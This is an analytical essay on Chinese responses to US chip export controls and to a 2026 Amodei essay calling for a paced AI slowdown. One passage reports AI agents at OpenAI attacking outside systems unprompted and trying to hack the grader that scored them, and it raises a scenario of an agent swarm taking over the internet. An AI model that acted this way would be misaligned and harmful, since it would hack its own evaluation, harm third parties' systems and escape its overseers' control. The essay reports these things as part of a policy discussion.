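For years Beijing condemned American limits on chip sales while Chinese companies and government bodies sought Nvidia's best chips through every available channel. Yang (2025), a critic of Beijing who wants a total export ban, describes how this changed during 2025. Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of abusing its market dominance and breaking promises it made over earlier acquisitions. They also questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

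On 13 January 2026 Washington cleared the way for sales of a better chip, the H200, to China, on condition that the US government received a 25 per cent fee. In *U.S. chip policy on China*, a column for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Moretti (2026) argues that China's progress might leave it with no need for large numbers of foreign chips. Moretti is an American academic, and he takes the point from a foreign newspaper. His column shows that the magazine's editors were willing to publish this argument for foreign readers, but it doesn't show what Chinese AI developers thought of the H200.

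Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for Nvidia's chips is poor evidence that China no longer needed them. Discouraging purchases from Nvidia gives Huawei and other Chinese designers customers even while their products are worse. Li Guojie had complained in 2018 that Chinese chips lacked such customers. The government also had a security reason for caution, since the American chips might contain tracking devices or the supply might stop again. Developers training models have different priorities, and reports in November 2026 that a Chinese university had obtained several H200s suggest that some demand remained.

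It is also hard to judge how many H200s China would have bought. Nvidia reported in late February that the US government had approved small amounts for customers based in China, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them. China had little to lose by calling the chips optional before Nvidia was ready to deliver them.

In the same column, Moretti calls American efforts to contain China futile, but he also quotes Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objecting to "blocking or restricting China". Liu said such attempts damaged both countries, which is milder than the Foreign Ministry's usual charge of malicious suppression.

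### Confidence or a licence to retaliate

Confidence may be replacing grievance. A country that can stop foreign production lines no longer has to present itself as a victim, and some of China's language has changed accordingly. When China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in November 2026, the trade researcher Zhou Mi said China was showing "goodwill and flexibility", according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Calling the extension goodwill implies that China could have enforced the ban instead. China still forbids sales of dual-use goods to American military users.

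The other interpretation is that grievance has become a reason to retaliate. Xi aimed his deterrent at foreigners who cut off China's supplies, so he assumed they would act first. USCC's table lists ten Chinese export-control measures from 2023 to 2025, seven of which were definite or likely responses to American actions. The researchers who chose the 63 technologies also justified stronger controls by citing "systemic suppression" and "comprehensive containment" by the West.

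The Commerce Ministry did not mention any grievance when it explained the October 2025 rules, which is evidence against this second interpretation. But it may have left grievances out for legal reasons, since China had lost the earlier case over its rare-earth quotas and a trade restriction is easier to defend as a security measure than as revenge. The omission therefore does not prove that officials had stopped feeling wronged.

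Chinese officials' choice of words seems to depend more on who is imposing the controls than on the year. They talk about security, international practice and responsibility when China restricts exports, and about suppression and discrimination when the United States does. They did both within days in November 2026, when the Commerce Ministry extended the rare-earth pause on the 9th and the Foreign Ministry protested against "discriminatory lists" on the 12th. Greater leverage has led officials to talk about security and responsibility, but they still complain about suppression. Measuring whether such complaints have become rarer would require a count like the one by Tan and colleagues, whose newspaper data end in 2021.

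The grievance behind China's new controls also has sources more recent than the Opium Wars. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues trace the design of the controls partly to China's long experience as a target of other countries' restrictions. In the 1950s, Western allies refused to sell China hundreds of items that they would sell to the Soviet Union. After the Cold War, member states kept China out of the Wassenaar Arrangement and two other export-control groups, citing its record on missiles and other weapons. China regarded these exclusions as discriminatory. Officials who remember them have a reason to want leverage of their own, regardless of what they learned at school about the century of humiliation.

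## September to November 2026: Chinese answers to the American slowdown call, and the summits that followed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. In it he also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, quickly endorsed the call to slow down. Chinese officials, newspapers and academics responded over the following week, and had to decide whether to treat the essay as a safety proposal, a technology control or both.

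### What the essay asks of AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

The second reason is an incident at OpenAI involving a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. They did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

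He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition between the companies makes an agreement legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

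Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Chinese readers could see from the essay, even without its passages about chips, that the slowdown was meant to keep America ahead. Amodei promises that pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he warns that refusing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers.

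### What it asks Washington to deny China

The restrictions are more direct. Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, where they can rent computing power without importing chips.

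Amodei also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised "distillation", in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. He wanted AI companies to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. He believed these measures together would hold China back enough to extend the American lead considerably within three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

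The restrictions and the slowdown depend on each other. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that an American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that if American companies slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and might either lose control of their systems or enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

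Under this rule, if American companies were six months ahead, they could delay a new model by up to six months for safety work. According to one estimate that circulated in China that week, Chinese models were only three to six months behind, much less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. He could get more time by widening the lead or by persuading China to slow down as well. Export controls help widen the lead but may well make China harder to persuade.

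Amodei accepted that pacing AI development worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. He called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", comparing it only with other autocracies. The Global Times report leaves out the words "autocratic country", which makes Amodei seem to admit that China leads the world.

### The July letter and the November sequel

The essay took its main phrase from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. The letter mainly asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

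In November, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. For example, he suggests that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He restates his international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

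The sequel mostly concerns the obligations American companies would have to their own government, so Chinese reactions to it would be a better test of attitudes to AI safety than reactions to the September essay. The test would be imperfect because Amodei still supports the export controls and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### What the two ministries said

The most authoritative reply to the September essay, and one of the mildest, came from Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who was asked about it at the ministry's regular press conference on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest, and he called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*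 (2026), an Associated Press story.

Guo was probably objecting to fear of China when he spoke of "fearmongering," so his remarks are poor evidence that the ministry thinks AI is safe. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that he was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American national security. Another article in the same newspaper obscures this context by presenting his remarks as a response to the "slow down" narrative in general.

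Guo's quoted remarks do not mention chips, containment or hegemony. His ministry had used much harsher language about much smaller matters, including the June report that Washington had decided against a new round of blacklisting. One likely reason for the restraint is that Xi Jinping and President Trump were due to meet ten days later, with AI governance on the agenda. Another is that Amodei runs a company, so the ministry did not have to answer him as it would a government.

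The Commerce Ministry seems to have been harsher only because of a mistake. Stan reports on the technology site The Next Web that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and credits the remark to a Global Times report of 14 September. But the ministry had said almost exactly this on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared.

The ministry was responding to three American security agencies, which the day before had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) makes clear that the "proof" of hegemony was the American announcements, as do Xinhua's Chinese text and Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), the Global Times' own story that evening. The report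 that Stan relied on brought up the old statement again. In the summary in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), the ministry is still answering the distillation charge.

The Next Web's article also says that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. The dates rule this out; the ministry was responding to an official government document. The error makes Beijing look more willing to denounce a safety proposal than it was.

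In its real statement that week, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The Chinese version includes a complaint, omitted from the English report, that unnamed American AI companies restrict customers by region in their user agreements. The ministry called these restrictions 霸王条款 ("overlord clauses"), an everyday Chinese expression for one-sided contract terms.

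The ministry spokesperson who made the charge of hegemony also offered talks on AI risk the same evening. The spokesperson said that the two presidents had already agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that China would take part on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". The spokesperson then threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies.

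### The "Cold War script"

The *Global Times* was less restrained in its commentary of 13 September, which foreign news agencies called an editorial. The full text appears in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose headline accuses America's "tech right" of producing a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. According to the commentary, the essay looks like a rational appeal for safety but conceals many provisions for containing China.

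This commentary does use the phrase 卡脖子. It says Amodei's idea is to "neck-choke" China first to widen the gap, and then seek conditional negotiations on slowing down together. It lists three measures: the ban on chips and equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and the protection of model weights.

Most of this summary is fair, but the newspaper added the strict order of choking first and negotiating later. Amodei wrote that his steps did not have to happen in strict sequence, and in November he described coordination and export controls as going on at the same time. The third measure is also hard to call choking, because a company that guards its weights against hackers is protecting its own property, and China has no more claim to those weights than to any other trade secret.

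English-speaking readers could easily miss the phrase. The passages quoted by ABC News and by The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) include "containment", "Cold War playbook" and "monopolistic hegemony", but do not mention neck-choking. In the ABC News story, an outside analyst, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, says that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a chokepoint.

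The commentary says that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks, ethical problems and the possibility of losing control, and that these are problems for all humanity. It argues that China is too large and too open a supplier of AI for any scheme to work without it, and that splitting the industry would make a loss of control more likely. This is a serious argument about safety, but it would be stronger if the newspaper had said what limits China might accept in return for being included.

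### Hu Xijin's cage

Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of the Global Times, wrote about the call on 13 September under a headline about the United States straining to suffocate China and suddenly getting a stitch in its side. He denied that Amodei had discovered a sense of responsibility towards humanity. He argued that American companies had built an enormous artificial brain they could no longer control, without the electricity, factories and practical uses that would make up its body.

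A day later, Hu (2026) was more generous in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*. He says he respects people in Chinese technology circles who took the appeal seriously, and believes Amodei does want to remove a real danger. But he thinks Amodei also wants to turn the slowdown into a "cage" for Chinese AI. He describes Amodei's essay as an attempt to hit two targets with one arrow.

Hu's second column is the better account of the essay because it allows that Amodei may have two motives. It also reports that some Chinese readers were sympathetic, which the official newspapers barely mention. Hu accepts that the danger is real, partly because nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, runs it on a separate computer so that it cannot steal their bank passwords.

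Hu is less careful about Chinese models. Western commentators had argued that open models, which anyone can download and alter, are more likely to escape control than closed ones. He calls this complete nonsense but gives no reason.

Hu's evidence of American hostility came from the previous few weeks, so he had little need to invoke the Opium War. By his account, a deputy director of the CIA had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage, and a former White House official had discussed bombing Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching human-level AI first. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that America would have no tomorrow if China won the race.

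### "Slow down" and "no moratorium" as one aim

Many American politicians rejected Amodei's call. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who thought that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony.

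The experts were right that Amodei and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead, and both men said so. But they disagreed about whether advanced AI might soon become uncontrollable and whether the government should limit American companies because of it. Someone who treats this disagreement as staged can explain any American policy as containment, because a slowdown holds China back and a refusal to slow down leaves it behind. On that reasoning, nothing an American government did about AI could count as evidence of good faith.

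Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst and one of Qi's interviewees, made the testable prediction that no company would actually slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. This is an ordinary collective action problem, and Amodei's plan for outside evaluators is an attempt to solve it. By November, according to its chief executive, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, though a company can let inspectors in without slowing down.

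Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, told Qi that Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others, and so expect whoever gets ahead to push them down. This reasoning is close to "the backward will be beaten", but Zhou attributes it to Americans and considers it mistaken.

### What the academics said about Amodei's motives

Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, told the Global Times that Amodei's remarks had several motives, including commercial ones. Chinese open models were competing with Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and number of developers using them. In her view, he wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect Anthropic's advantage. Her objection was to these restrictions. Because Xiao works on international AI governance, she is a more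 likely partner for American safety researchers than the newspaper's usual commentators.

The report also quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, who found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, also quoted, directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei. Liu said that companies gain from making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company that seems to control the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure" and investors value it accordingly. But Liu also warned that the long-term risks should be taken seriously.

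The newspaper published its fullest case for a commercial motive on 18 September, in *GT Economic Investigates*. The essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The company had also committed to buying huge amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that safety tests and audits would cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, and so would slow the leaders' competitors more than the leaders.

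These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and most of them also apply to the parts of the essay that do not concern China. But they do not settle whether the dangers are real, because a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. The company's computing contracts could be a sign of insincerity, but they also fit Amodei's stated view that a company should not slow down alone more than its lead allows.

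### Sorting the answers

The main replies can be classified using the three categories applied earlier to official statements on chips: explicit memory of the years before 1949, unequal treatment, and trade complaints. The Commerce Ministry's statement came before the essay but is included for comparison.

| Date | Text | Explicit memory | Unequal treatment | Trade complaint | 卡脖子 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
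| 9 September | Commerce Ministry, on distillation | None | Hegemony, suppression, double standards | Monopoly of computing power, politicised commerce | No |
| 13 September | *Global Times* commentary | None | Containment, hegemony, Cold War | Technical barriers, split supply chains | Yes |
| 14 September | Foreign Ministry, as quoted | None | None | None | No |
| 14 September | Hu Xijin's second column | None | Hostility, blockade and suppression, a cage | Politics used to win what the market would not give | No |
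| 16 September | Qi's article | None | Containment, hegemony | Protectionism, split supply chains | No |

None of the five mentions the century of humiliation, and one uses the neck-choking phrase. The same is true of the criticisms by Xiao, Xiang and Liu Shaoshan. When these writers made a historical comparison, they chose the Cold War, as Chinese officials usually had when objecting to the chip controls.

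Guo, answering for the Foreign Ministry, complained that hostile talk damages international cooperation on AI. This answer does not fit any of the categories, and a government that regarded such cooperation as a trap would not usually make that complaint.

The sample is small and leans heavily on one newspaper group. It leaves out ordinary internet users, who might have made a comparison with the Opium War, as Tsinghua students did when Christina Knight interviewed them about sanctions. The table is evidence of what officials and prominent commentators chose to publish in a week shortly before a summit.

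### Would they have objected without the chip request?

An essay calling for a government to stop selling chips to China in order to slow it down is a proposal for containment in the ordinary sense, and Chinese readers did not need the memory of 1842 to call it that. Their reactions to an American safety proposal that does not call for withholding chips would be needed to tell whether that memory also affected their response.

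The best earlier example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. It asked for no restrictions on China, and the scientists Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed it seven months after Washington had imposed sweeping chip controls. This shows that the statement's American origin alone did not deter them. But signing a single sentence about extinction required no sacrifice, whereas a slowdown would require a large one from China. The two scientists also do not represent the government.

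The July 2026 letter is closer in subject to Amodei's essay. Hu mentions it as background in his first column, saying that more than a thousand AI employees, including Amodei, had signed it. He accuses Amodei of bad faith but does not criticize the other signatories. One passing reference is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the chip request had provoked him rather than the idea of pacing.

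The essay's critics attacked different parts of it. The *Global Times* commentary lists only the chip, distillation and security measures as containment, and does not discuss the embedded evaluators. Hu's second column does the same. Ma Jihua and Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi also interviewed, attacked the slowdown itself, as did several people in the longer *Global Times* investigation. They called it a way for companies to protect their position or excuse disappointing investment returns.

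Critics in the United States said the same. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei wanted to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The *Global Times* quoted both men with approval. Shultz, an American journalist who often criticizes Anthropic, accused Amodei of "begging for an AI Cold War", a charge very close to the Chinese newspaper's.

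This is the strongest evidence that the main Chinese objections do not depend on Chinese history. Critics who had not been taught Chinese history also saw the essay as a commercial manoeuvre and a new Cold War. Memory of that history might still have made Chinese readers angrier or more certain, but comparing arguments cannot measure that effect.

If China joined a verified slowdown, outsiders might have to inspect Chinese laboratories. Giving foreigners special rights on Chinese soil would resemble the treaty ports much more closely than a refusal to sell chips does, yet none of the five texts in the table raises this. The question may not have seemed urgent because Amodei had said little about how verification in China would work. It could become much more sensitive if negotiators ever discussed actual inspections.

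In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Salib (2026) attributes Chinese resistance to self-interest alone. He argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Any country strong enough to refuse such a deal would presumably do the same. He proposes that Washington use the threat of "throttling" trade to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

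Salib's explanation is simpler than one based on humiliation, and it accounts for the contradiction that Xiang complained about. But "throttle" is an unfortunate word for Salib to use, because it literally means to squeeze someone's throat. A Chinese translator could accurately render it as 掐脖子, the more violent variant of "neck-choking". A threat meant to bring about an equal agreement would then sound in Chinese like the practice that officials have denounced since 2018.

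### What the governments did

The two governments were already preparing to talk when the essay appeared. Reuters reported, in the story carried by The Straits Times, that they planned to discuss the safety risks of the most advanced AI in mid-September and might raise the subject at the presidents' meeting on 24 September. Neither government withdrew because of the distillation dispute or the *Global Times* commentary.

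During Xi's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline would help in a case like the one that had alarmed him, where AI agents attack outside systems and the victims may not know whether the cause is an accident or a hostile state.

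The hotline went further than the Geneva talks of 2024, which had produced no lasting arrangement, but it did not require either country to slow its research, open a laboratory to inspectors, change its export rules or decide who was ahead. Lee's question to the Associated Press therefore remained open: if the United States wants China's cooperation on the most advanced AI while restricting the computing power needed to build it, what would that cooperation consist of?

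Washington reportedly issued a rule on chips and remote computing on 16 November, and Beijing formally protested the next day. The two sides still met in Shenzhen on the 19th, where they reportedly discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI and a human role in military decisions that involve it. If these reports are correct, the new control and the protest did not prevent a meeting on AI risk, just as the Chinese protest in Geneva had not.

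Harsh language has therefore done little to prevent talks or modest agreements. Chinese officials have condemned American hegemony in the same statement that proposed a dialogue, and American officials have attended the dialogue while tightening controls. Both sides seem to treat the protests as routine.

In September, China's rhetoric was a smaller obstacle to an agreement to slow down than Trump's rejection of the idea and the terms of the plan itself. Without Trump's support, Amodei could offer China nothing in exchange for its restraint. The plan also tied the American slowdown to the size of the American lead, which Chinese negotiators could hardly accept because it would reward Washington for every month it held China back.

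The rhetoric could still make such an agreement harder to accept later. The *Global Times* has called a slowdown a Cold War script and Hu has called it a cage, so a Chinese official who wanted to sign an agreement would have to explain why this version was different. The easiest way would be to point to a change in the terms, such as equal limits on both countries or some relaxation of the chip controls, neither of which Amodei's sequel offered.
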